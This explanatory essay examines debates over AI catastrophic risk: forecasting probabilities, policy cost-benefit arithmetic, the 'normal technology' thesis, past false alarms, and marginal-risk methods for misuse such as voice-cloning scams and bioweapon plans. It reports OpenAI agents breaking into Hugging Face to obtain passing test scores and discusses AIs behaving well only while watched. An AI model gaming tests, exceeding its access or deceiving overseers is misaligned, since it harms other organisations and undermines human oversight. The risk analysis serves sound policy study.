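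Words such as "plausible" don't solve the problem either. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% somewhat plausible. Two people could both choose "very plausible" when one meant 5% and the other 50%, a disagreement that numbers would at least have revealed.

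A number can also be too precise for the knowledge behind it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). His figure is a reasonable way to say the danger is far from negligible, but it gives a government no reason to prefer an estimate of 10% to one of 3%.

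Amodei objects that the outcome depends on what people choose to do, which is a reason to give several probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for separate estimates for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, also argues that probabilities let people find out who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about progress, since they accept forecasts of milestones that people can define clearly and check, but they object to treating success on those questions as evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

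### How the forecasters have done

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models scored significantly higher than both groups expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts.

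The superforecasters did worse than the tournament's other forecasters on AI progress, the part of the subject that people have since been able to check. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 advice that anyone who trusted the tournament's estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' much lower ones.

It doesn't follow that their estimates of extinction were too low, because someone can expect AI to improve quickly and still think it will be safe. But the experts on the institute's 2026 panel gave a median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 that is five times higher if progress is rapid. Anyone who agrees that rapid progress makes a catastrophe more likely should raise their estimate if they find that AI is improving faster than they expected.

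The tournament's report says that "few minds were changed" by debate, although participants could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from views of the world that go well beyond AI. Since months of argument left such a wide gap, the numbers probably depend heavily on what people believed beforehand. This doesn't mean they were stubborn, since nobody could offer the other side a decisive new fact.

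Some forecasts can soon be checked against new facts. In April 2026 the institute began a survey asking how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest so far was 1.5 hours and that the median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours. METR added a new model to its measurements on May 8, before the survey had closed. Such results can show within months who misjudges the pace of AI, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would be hostile.

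### One policy at three probabilities

Suppose a government is considering a $50 billion safety rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. It values each life at $1.25 million, so the loss would be $1,000 trillion. It expects the rule to reduce the probability of the catastrophe by one hundredth of whatever that probability is.

The rule's expected benefit is the probability of the catastrophe, times the share of that probability the rule removes, times the loss. At a probability of 1%, that is 0.01 × 0.01 × $1,000 trillion, or $100 billion, so the rule is worth its cost. The table compares it with two equally effective rules, one cheaper and one more expensive.

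| Probability of catastrophe | Expected benefit | Rule costing $5 billion | Rule costing $50 billion | Rule costing $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 billion | Adopt | Reject | Reject |
| 1% | $100 billion | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |
| 10% | $1 trillion | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |

People whose estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold can therefore agree on both the cheapest rule and the most expensive one. The break-even probability for the $50 billion rule is 0.5%, so people who put the risk at 1% or 10% would support it, and someone who puts it at 0.1% would not. One of Hanania's readers similarly said that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy.

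The break-even point also shows which evidence would be useful. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a catastrophe of this size by 2030 a 0.08% chance if AI progress is slow and a 1% chance if it is rapid. Only the second figure is high enough to justify the $50 billion rule. A government that trusted the panel could therefore base its decision on the speed of AI progress, which is much easier to measure than the probability of catastrophe.

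A government that can't choose between the three probabilities has to weigh them. If it considers them equally credible, it should use their average, 3.7%, nearly all of which comes from the 10% estimate. It should therefore adopt the $50 billion rule, even though it might well believe the true risk is small. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor worry about unfounded high numbers. They also warn against counting everyone who might ever be born, which can make the loss so large that even a tiny probability justifies almost any cost. The example counts only people who would die in the catastrophe.

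Low estimates can mislead too. Some of the institute's forecasters expected earlier, smaller disasters to lead to protective rules, so they doubted that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity. A government can't use such a forecast as a reason to reject the rules, because the forecast would have been higher without them.

The estimate of how much the rule would reduce the risk is as much a guess as the probabilities are. If the rule removed only a thousandth of the risk, the break-even probability would rise from 0.5% to 5%. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions on AI development make catastrophe more likely, a higher probability weakens the case for them. At a 10% probability, a rule that increased the risk by one hundredth would add $1 trillion in expected losses to its cost, so the more someone fears AI, the more reason they have to find out whether the rule would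 work.

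## Do past technologies, false alarms or commercial motives count against the warnings?

Most people can't check a probability of catastrophe, but they can ask how earlier technologies and warnings turned out, and what the person warning them stands to gain. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore the probabilities. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the most detailed comparison of AI with earlier technologies.

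They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic new laws or a scientific breakthrough, and that will transform the economy over decades. They don't mean that it is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal", but the word matters less than the claims about speed and control.

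### From a new method to everyday use

Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then build products with it, and people and organisations decide whether to adopt them. Each step has its own pace, and faster invention does little to speed up adoption. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise productivity, because factory owners had to learn to rearrange their buildings, machines and staff around it.

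Counting users can make adoption look faster than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to workers getting a quarter more done in those hours.

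Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because learning by trial and error on the road would have caused crashes.

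Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (the ability to change one's surroundings). People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become more capable indefinitely, but they think people can still decide how much power it gets by limiting each system to the access its task requires, monitoring it and making its actions reversible. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable AI to take power that nobody gave it, so they think the outcome depends on its goals.

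In a famous thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole world to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, people would stop using it long before they put it in charge of anything important. That reply works for a system too literal-minded to hide its faults, but people might give more power to an AI that behaved well only while they were watching. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception "a mere engineering problem" and expect better AI to help detect it. They may be right, but that is a forecast that detection will keep up with deception, and the history of electricity has nothing comparable.

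### The theory after a year

The forecast of slow economic change was holding up in the spring of 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted it even though he thinks AI's dangers are abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor replied to his article, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. According to the reply, Thompson pointed out that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Averages can hide losses among particular workers, such as people looking for a first job, but these are hard to reconcile with a sudden replacement of most human labour.

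In the summer of 2026, according to the newsletter *AI #175*, a company called UpDoc announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its platform, on which AI agents can adjust a patient's medication and order laboratory tests. A regulator had to agree first and a doctor still has to oversee the agents, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expected dangerous uses to spread, although the clearance seems fast for a field where they expected caution. Clearance also doesn't mean that many hospitals have handed these tasks to agents.

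Software has changed much faster. In 2025, AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that AI's abilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly, and that their own profession was the first to face the question of how to adapt. The theory can explain this, because programmers can test code immediately and undo most mistakes.

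But the same explanation makes the theory less reassuring about loss of control. The limits on speed apply mostly to hospitals, banks and factories. In *AI 2027*, the danger starts at an AI company that uses its own models for research. Such a company doesn't need to find customers or redesign a factory, and it usually doesn't need a regulator's permission.

Narayanan now says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. That possibility doesn't worry him much, because he thinks no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI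 agents produced. The three researchers see a growing gap between tasks with easily verified results, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks.

These results are useful evidence against the view that AI could already replace AI researchers in 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor plan to repeat the tests with newer models. But in their original essay they rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and saw no need to plan for what might follow them. Their framework now depends on a question they are still investigating.

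Their prediction about where danger would come from has held up badly. They wrote that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They also thought that agents designed to maximise a single score over a long period would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". But OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face to get passing scores. No customer had adopted the model mainly responsible, nobody had authorised it to enter another company's computers, and the agents were effective enough to do harm.

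Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI neglected the controls they recommend, since it had reduced the models' safeguards and missed several warning signs. But they also predicted that market forces would do the most to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. Those forces didn't stop one of the leading companies from losing control of its agents during a test.

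They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is hard to test. In one experiment they discuss, an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, and they object that people often give to charity anyway. Refuting the prediction would require evidence of AI talking people into something that clearly harms them, such as handing over their bank password, and few ethics committees would approve that experiment.

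Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe their worldview as almost tautological and say that rival worldviews can seem that way to the people who hold them. They were surprised that their essay gained support when GPT-5 disappointed people, since they didn't regard one model's release as a test of it. This is consistent, but it also means that an impressive model wouldn't be much evidence against their view. More specific tests are better, such as whether people hold off on risky uses of AI until they are proven safe, and whether agents do serious harm before anyone deploys them.

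*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that AI will diffuse slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. The dispute over control matters more for catastrophic risk. Slow adoption protects people's jobs for a while, but an agent that escaped its operators wouldn't have to wait for customers to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the same point about misuse in their reply to Thompson, where they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of adoption. They also excluded military AI from their original essay, which is a large omission because a government at war may give a weapon more power than a hospital would ever give a diagnostic tool.

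### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defence against catastrophe should be resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals and power companies could use AI to find flaws in their own software, and suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen orders. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI. A government might do this by banning open-weight models or requiring a licence to release a model.

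They argue that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to make. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and by their estimate open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A ban would therefore have to become steadily harsher to keep working. It would also leave more people dependent on a few companies' models, so attackers could exploit a flaw in one model everywhere it is used.

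They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government feared that encryption would help criminals hide. After the courts and later administrations relaxed the rules, encryption made online banking and shopping possible. The comparison shows that restricting a technology can do harm, but encryption could never have acted on its own. Thompson thinks extraordinary rules are justified for AI because its dangers can emerge without even its developers knowing.

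Some measures, such as early-warning systems, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers, help whichever side is right. Others reduce one danger but worsen another. Releasing models openly gives defenders good tools and weakens monopolies, but it would be reckless if one of those models could become uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such releases cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

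Narayanan and Kapoor give loss of control less weight partly because they regard it as a "speculative" risk, one whose true probability may be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether it was on course to hit. The AI Futures Project objects to neglecting a risk because it is speculative. The asteroid example supports that objection, because astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by watching the asteroid more closely. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on AI's dangers. But the astronomers had seven years before the possible impact, and nobody knows whether research on AI will produce an answer in time.

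Resilience is a good policy for disasters that a society can recover from. Only measures that work beforehand can help against extinction, and some of those may have to be restrictions. Resilience also requires competent government. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the United States has not taken concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which both sides want. They think this is a reason to improve ordinary policymaking. A supporter of restrictions could reply that an imperfect ban is still preferable if a government can impose it this year and would never build better defences.

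### A century of predicted doom

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) compares AI warnings with earlier predictions of disaster. After the First World War, Britain's prime minister warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably towards a third world war" and that he didn't believe anything could prevent it. Mueller adds that people later described the rise of Japan, then China, then terrorism as grave threats.

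CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* adds two more false alarms to the list. The New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, and writers in the early 1970s thought the Earth couldn't sustain four billion people. It now has eight billion. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds pollution and global warming, but warming is still under way, so it can't yet count as a false alarm.

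A failed prediction may have been wrong from the start, or people may have prevented what it described. The table roughly divides past predictions along these lines and includes the ozone layer, which critics of alarm tend to leave out.

| Warning | What happened | Why the worst did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Coal will run out and industrial civilisation will end (1860s) | Industry kept growing | The warning was wrong: people found oil, gas and other sources of energy |
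| The next war will destroy European civilisation (1920s and 1930s) | The war killed tens of millions, but armies hardly used poison gas | People acted in part: governments issued masks and threatened to retaliate in kind |
| Overpopulation will cause mass starvation (1960s and 1970s) | The population doubled and food production more than kept pace | Both: forecasters underestimated farming, and plant breeders worked hard to increase harvests |
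| A nuclear war is coming (1950s to 1980s) | No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 | People acted, through deterrence and arms control, and they were lucky |
| Industrial gases will destroy the ozone layer (1970s and 1980s) | The layer thinned and then began to recover | People acted: a treaty of 1987 phased the gases out |

Nuclear war is the hardest case to classify. In September 1983, four years after Morgenthau's prediction, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a malfunction. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might still have held back. Nobody can say whether Morgenthau badly misjudged the danger or described a real one that the world happened to escape.

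Mueller approves of a New York Times editorial that says "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." This is a good answer to Morgenthau's fatalism. But people have to believe an innovation is dangerous before they decide to restrain it, so Mueller's argument gives some support to those trying to persuade them. Coxon and Amodei, unlike Morgenthau, think people can prevent the disaster.

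Mueller also complains that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who gave a 10% chance of extinction will claim to have been 90% right. They shouldn't, because neither one survival nor a handful of false alarms can confirm or refute a 10% forecast. Suppose each of four past technologies had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all four would pass without one is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. It would take 29 such technologies for the chance of no catastrophe to fall below 5%.

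The historical record also can't show that the danger of extinction was small, because any surviving civilisation would find no extinction in its past. Imagine a thousand planets whose inhabitants each develop four technologies, and each technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The inhabitants would survive all four on about 656 planets, leaving no historians on the other 344. Historians on every surviving planet would find four alarms and no extinctions, as they would if the technologies had been harmless.

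If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, you would expect some to have killed a tenth or a third of humanity, leaving survivors to record it. None has, and the Second World War killed about 3%. That is some evidence that past technologies were not extremely dangerous, but weak evidence about one that people haven't built yet.

Palladium suggests that Western society simply has an appetite for predictions of technological doom. As evidence, it says that such fears were absent when the Industrial Revolution began in the 1770s, and that even in the 1860s only the worry about coal came close. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, instead says we should expect people to fear an apocalypse once science can produce weapons of mass destruction at limited cost. The timing fits both explanations equally well, since nobody in the 1770s could have built a nuclear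 bomb.

A new alarm is weak evidence of a new danger if alarms come from a cultural appetite for them, but if they come from people's growing power to destroy, alarms should become more common as the danger grows. Palladium itself accepts that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately. The record of past alarms is a good reason to distrust someone who offers only certainty that disaster is coming, or who assumes that people will do nothing about it, but judging the danger from AI still requires examining how AI works.

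### Who gains from a warning

The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose technology most people cannot understand. If so, insiders who warn that their product could kill everyone are also boasting about it. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how news coverage of these warnings decides who counts as an expert. Ball says reporters too readily believe industry insiders, whether the insiders promise wonders or warn of doom, and ignore other critics or treat them as token sceptics.

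A writer in The Wire Science wonders "why Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One of the writer's answers is that companies sacrifice much less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm they already do. That explanation makes sense for warnings about distant systems. A chief executive can easily sign a statement about extinction, but paying the artists and writers whose work trained a model could be very expensive.

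Still, telling customers that your product may be uncontrollable is an odd way to sell it. Tobacco companies did the opposite, denying for decades that cigarettes cause cancer. A bank might be impressed that a model can break into computers, but it would also have reason to keep the model off its own. Officials who believe the warnings may also interfere with sales. *AI #175* describes how Anthropic's model Fable returned in the summer of 2026 after a few weeks' absence, and criticizes the precedent of the government ordering models offline on 90 minutes' notice. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's warnings caused that intervention, but a company that persuades officials its models are dangerous has to expect more interventions like it.

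Some rules would also help large companies by burdening smaller rivals, so a company might be willing to accept these costs. General talk of future superintelligence does a company little harm and may attract investors. OpenAI's disclosure that its own agents had attacked another company embarrassed OpenAI and brought in outside investigators. The disclosure deserves more trust than the general talk because it hurt OpenAI, and particularly because those investigators could check it.

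The marketing charge also doesn't explain where the warnings came from. Ball himself traces the story of artificial beings that threaten humanity back to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* in 1818, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared the year before OpenAI was founded. Companies can exploit a fear they didn't create. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Yudkowsky and Soares sell a book but no AI models. *AI Risks (2023)* divides the people giving warnings into factions that fear the far future, are alarmed by present chatbots and fake videos, or want business revenue. The third group's commercial motive doesn't discredit the first two groups.

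Sceptics have interests too. Investors in AI such as Andreessen, and the founders of companies such as Mechanize, generally benefit when governments leave AI companies alone. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book and have founded an organisation on its principles, so it would be awkward for them if the theory turned out to be wrong, though neither project depends on selling AI. The LessWrong post *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar charge against their readers, saying the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but readers' motives don't affect whether hospitals will adopt AI slowly.

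These attacks matter when someone asks people to trust their judgment. Suppose an expert would warn you 80% of the time if a danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Her warning should multiply your odds that the danger is real by four. If her employer would make her warn you 80% of the time either way, her warning shouldn't change your odds. When Hubinger says he puts the chance of extinction above 10%, he is largely asking people to trust his judgment, so it is fair to ask what might have influenced it.

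Other people can check an argument without trusting whoever made it. A used-car salesman's commission is a reason to doubt him when he says a car is in good condition, but it doesn't affect the result if your own mechanic tests the brakes. The commission is still a reason to look for faults he didn't mention, and people with a stake in AI may likewise leave out inconvenient evidence. The remedy is to look for what both sceptics and people who give warnings have left out.

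By October 2026 both sides were questioning motives. According to the newsletter *AI #189*, people trying to halt the growing support for AI safety mainly attacked anyone associated with it, especially effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. The newsletter's author supports AI safety, so isn't neutral. But such attacks can't establish whether the Hugging Face incident was a sign of worse to come, and people can investigate that regardless of who funds whom.

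### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Stilgoe and other critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, and showed others headlines about immediate harms, such as bias, or about AI's benefits. They then asked how concerned the participants were about different risks.

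The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more than extinction did. Hoes said in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* uses the result to argue that people who worry about one danger from AI generally don't worry less about the others.

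The sample is large, and Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so this is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. But a person answering a survey can worry about many things at once, while a parliamentary committee has limited time and a newspaper has few reporters. Stilgoe's complaint is about regulation and Bender's is about whom reporters treat as experts, and showing people a few headlines in an online survey can't test either.

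Legislators' actions give a little more evidence. *AI as Normal Technology* reports that American state legislators introduced 700 bills related to AI in 2024, the year after the statement on extinction, and that dozens passed. The statement evidently didn't stop them from dealing with AI, though they might have done more without it. Congress hasn't acted even on measures that both sides support, which suggests that gridlock is a bigger obstacle there than competition for attention.

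Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that communication about existential risk had not mobilised the public in a sustained way. Public concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigns that failed to hold the public's attention are unlikely to have taken much of it away from other causes. But they wrote in November 2025, ten months before Coxon's resignation put extinction on the evening news, so their finding may not hold for the debate since then.

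## How can a claim about misuse be broken into parts that can be checked?

"AI will help criminals" is too broad to check. Somebody could test a more specific claim, such as "A gang with a voice-cloning program will get more money out of pensioners than the same gang with only a telephone", because it specifies the criminals, their tool and what they would do without it.

People often leave out that last part. Swindlers phoned pensioners long before AI, so a gang that uses a voice-cloning program might have stolen much of the money without it. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what existing tools and other available models already pose.

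Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method around this idea. They designed it for open-weight models, because a developer can't take back a downloaded copy and usually can't see how it is used. The 25 authors include Kapoor and Narayanan, and several others worked for organisations that release or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They may have hoped to find little danger, but their method is only a list of things to find out, adapted from computer security, and someone who fears open models can use it just as well.

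They illustrate why the comparison matters with an open model that can provide accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics. A researcher who considers only the model will find this alarming, but one who notices that the same information is on the internet may not.

### Six questions about a cloned voice

Suppose a grandmother gets a call from someone who sounds just like her grandson. He says he is in jail and needs bail money at once. To judge how much AI adds to this scam, an analyst who followed Kapoor and colleagues would do six things:

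1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. A small gang finds a clip of the grandson on social media, copies his voice with a program on a laptop and makes the call. A gang that can also fake his phone number is a more serious threat.
2. Describe the existing risk without the model. Impostors already play the grandson in their own voices and blame a bad line for the difference. The analyst needs to know how many people they call, how many pay and how much.
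3. Describe the existing defences. The grandmother can hang up and ring her grandson, and her bank may question a large transfer. The analyst should find out how often these precautions work, since a list of them doesn't show that.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. If 10 calls in 1,000 succeed in the impostor's own voice and 15 in 1,000 succeed in a cloned one, cloning accounts for five successes, not 15. A news story about one deceived grandmother can't supply this figure, because she might have believed the impostor anyway.
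5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Families could agree on a password. A commercial cloning service could demand proof that the speaker consents, but this wouldn't stop a gang that runs an open-weight program on its own laptop.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The comparison in the fourth item assumes that people will go on trusting a familiar voice as much as they do now. If they become warier, cloning will add less.

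Someone who thinks the danger is overblown can now say which part of the claim they dispute. They might accept that cloned voices are convincing but doubt that the voices fool many people who wouldn't have paid an ordinary impostor.

### Seven studies, one of them complete

Kapoor and colleagues applied the list to seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse that people commonly feared from open models. The voice-cloning study dated from 2019 and the other six from 2023.

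| Kind of misuse | What the study argued or found | What it left out or barely covered |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted scam emails | Criminals with little skill could leave the writing to a model | Whether existing email protections would stop the messages |
| Cyberattacks | Open models could help people write malicious software | How common such attacks already were, and evidence that open models had contributed |
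| Disinformation | Models make propaganda cheaper to write | The cost of spreading it, and whether it works |
| Biological weapons | Untrained people could obtain and make a pandemic virus | How someone might do so without a model, and controls on buying materials |
| Voice-cloning scams | Criminals could use cloned voices for fraud | How well existing defences worked, and a direct comparison with other tools |
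| Sexual images of people without their consent | Open models drove the growth of services that make them | Existing defences, and a comparison with Photoshop |
| Sexual images of children | Most of the computer-generated images came from one family of open models | Nothing, since it covered all six items |

Six of the seven analyses were therefore incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues concluded only that the studies, on their own, hadn't shown that open models increased the danger, so those six dangers could still be large.

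The disinformation study shows why the missing items matter. It found that a model could cut the cost of writing propaganda. But a propagandist also has to maintain fake accounts and keep moderators from removing them. Kapoor and colleagues think this probably costs far more than the writing, in which case even free writing would reduce the total cost very little.

They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images. Photoshop could already produce such images, but people could adapt open models to depict a particular person, and others with no expertise could then use the adapted models, sometimes on a phone. They judged the added risk low for programs that search software for flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too.

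That second judgment dates from February 2024, when they knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model in this way. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Because they stated those assumptions, a reader in late 2026 knows what to check before relying on the judgment.

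Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh a model's dangers against its benefits and can't find a danger that nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI itself takes over. Developers have been slow to adopt even the basic comparison. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically measure open models against existing tools and other companies' models.

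### Seven steps at even odds

The six items don't tell an analyst how to combine the evidence about a plan with many steps. If every step must succeed, the chance of the whole plan is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera uses this arithmetic to argue that an unskilled attacker would almost certainly fail. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or 0.78%. She writes that the overall odds will remain extremely low even if a language model helps with some of the steps. The table shows how different kinds of help would change the odds in her example, whatever the seven steps are.

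| Help from the model | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Compared with no help | Chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78% | – | 54% |
| One step rises to 90% | 1.4% | 1.8 times | 76% |
| One step becomes certain | 1.6% | 2 times | 79% |
| All seven steps rise to 70% | 8.2% | 10.5 times | Over 99.9% |

Olvera is right about help with a single step of this kind. Raising a step's chance of success from p to q multiplies the whole plan's chance by q/p, so even perfect help with a 50% step can only double it. But modest help with every step makes the plan about ten times as likely to succeed, without changing any one step's chance very much.

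Her argument also fails if the model helps with the one step that was stopping everyone. Suppose a plan has seven steps, six with a 90% chance of success each and one with a 1% chance. The plan succeeds about 0.5% of the time. If a model raises the chance of success on the hard step to 50%, the plan succeeds about 27% of the time.

The reverse case supports Olvera. If a model made six steps certain to succeed but didn't help with a seventh that had a 1% chance, the whole plan would still have only a 1% chance of success. She thinks that models help substantially with research and planning for biological weapons, but that the difficult steps that remain are physical, such as growing and testing an organism. An analyst should therefore find out which step is hardest and whether the model helps with it before counting how many other steps it makes easier.

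The analyst also partly chooses the number of steps. If he cut each of the seven steps in two and again gave every piece a 50% chance, the result would fall to 0.006%, though the plan hadn't changed. To keep each original step at 50%, he would have to give each half about a 71% chance, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Someone who gives every step a 50% chance can make almost any plan, even one that people carry out every day, look impossible by listing enough steps.

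### Retries, shared skill and shared mistakes

The last column of the table shows why a tiny chance per attempt isn't always reassuring. A hundred independent attempts at 0.78% each have about a 54% chance of producing at least one success, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.9922¹⁰⁰, or about 46%. If only one group ever tries, the chance of success is still 0.78%.

Attackers may also be able to repeat a single step without starting again. With up to three independent tries at each step, a 50% chance of success becomes 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The chance of completing all seven steps then rises from 0.78% to 39%. Olvera leaves retries out of her calculation, but her description of laboratory work shows why they would be hard. Samples spoil, a group that skips a test may not discover its mistake until three steps later, and people working in secret can't safely call a repair technician.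 So a model that helped the group work out what had gone wrong could be very useful, even if it didn't make any step easier on the first try.

The simple product also assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. But a person who has completed six difficult steps is probably good at this kind of work. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step only 10% of the time. The average chance of passing each step is 50%, but about 24% of attackers would complete all seven, nearly all of them skilled.

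When the steps in a misuse scenario depend on one another, analysts can estimate how likely each step is once the earlier ones have succeeded. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does so with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of one event can depend on others. It estimates the risk from attacks ranging from phishing to espionage, first assuming that attackers get no significant benefit from AI and then that they all make full use of it.

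Dependence between attempts usually lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. If a chatbot gives a hundred people advice with the same serious mistake, all hundred will fail. In the extreme case, where all attempts succeed or fail together, a hundred have no better chance than one. However, if the first group to succeed publishes its method, later attempts become much more dangerous.

### From chances to harm

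To compare one misuse with another, an analyst also needs to know how often people will attempt it and how much damage a success does:

Expected added harm = number of attempts × change in the chance of success × harm per success

Suppose the gang makes 10,000 calls a year, cloning raises its success rate from 1% to 1.5%, and each victim loses $5,000. The expected added harm is 10,000 × 0.005 × $5,000, or $250,000 a year.

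The change in the scam's success rate has to be given in percentage points. If we know only that cloning makes the scam 50% more successful, we can't tell how many more people it hurts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

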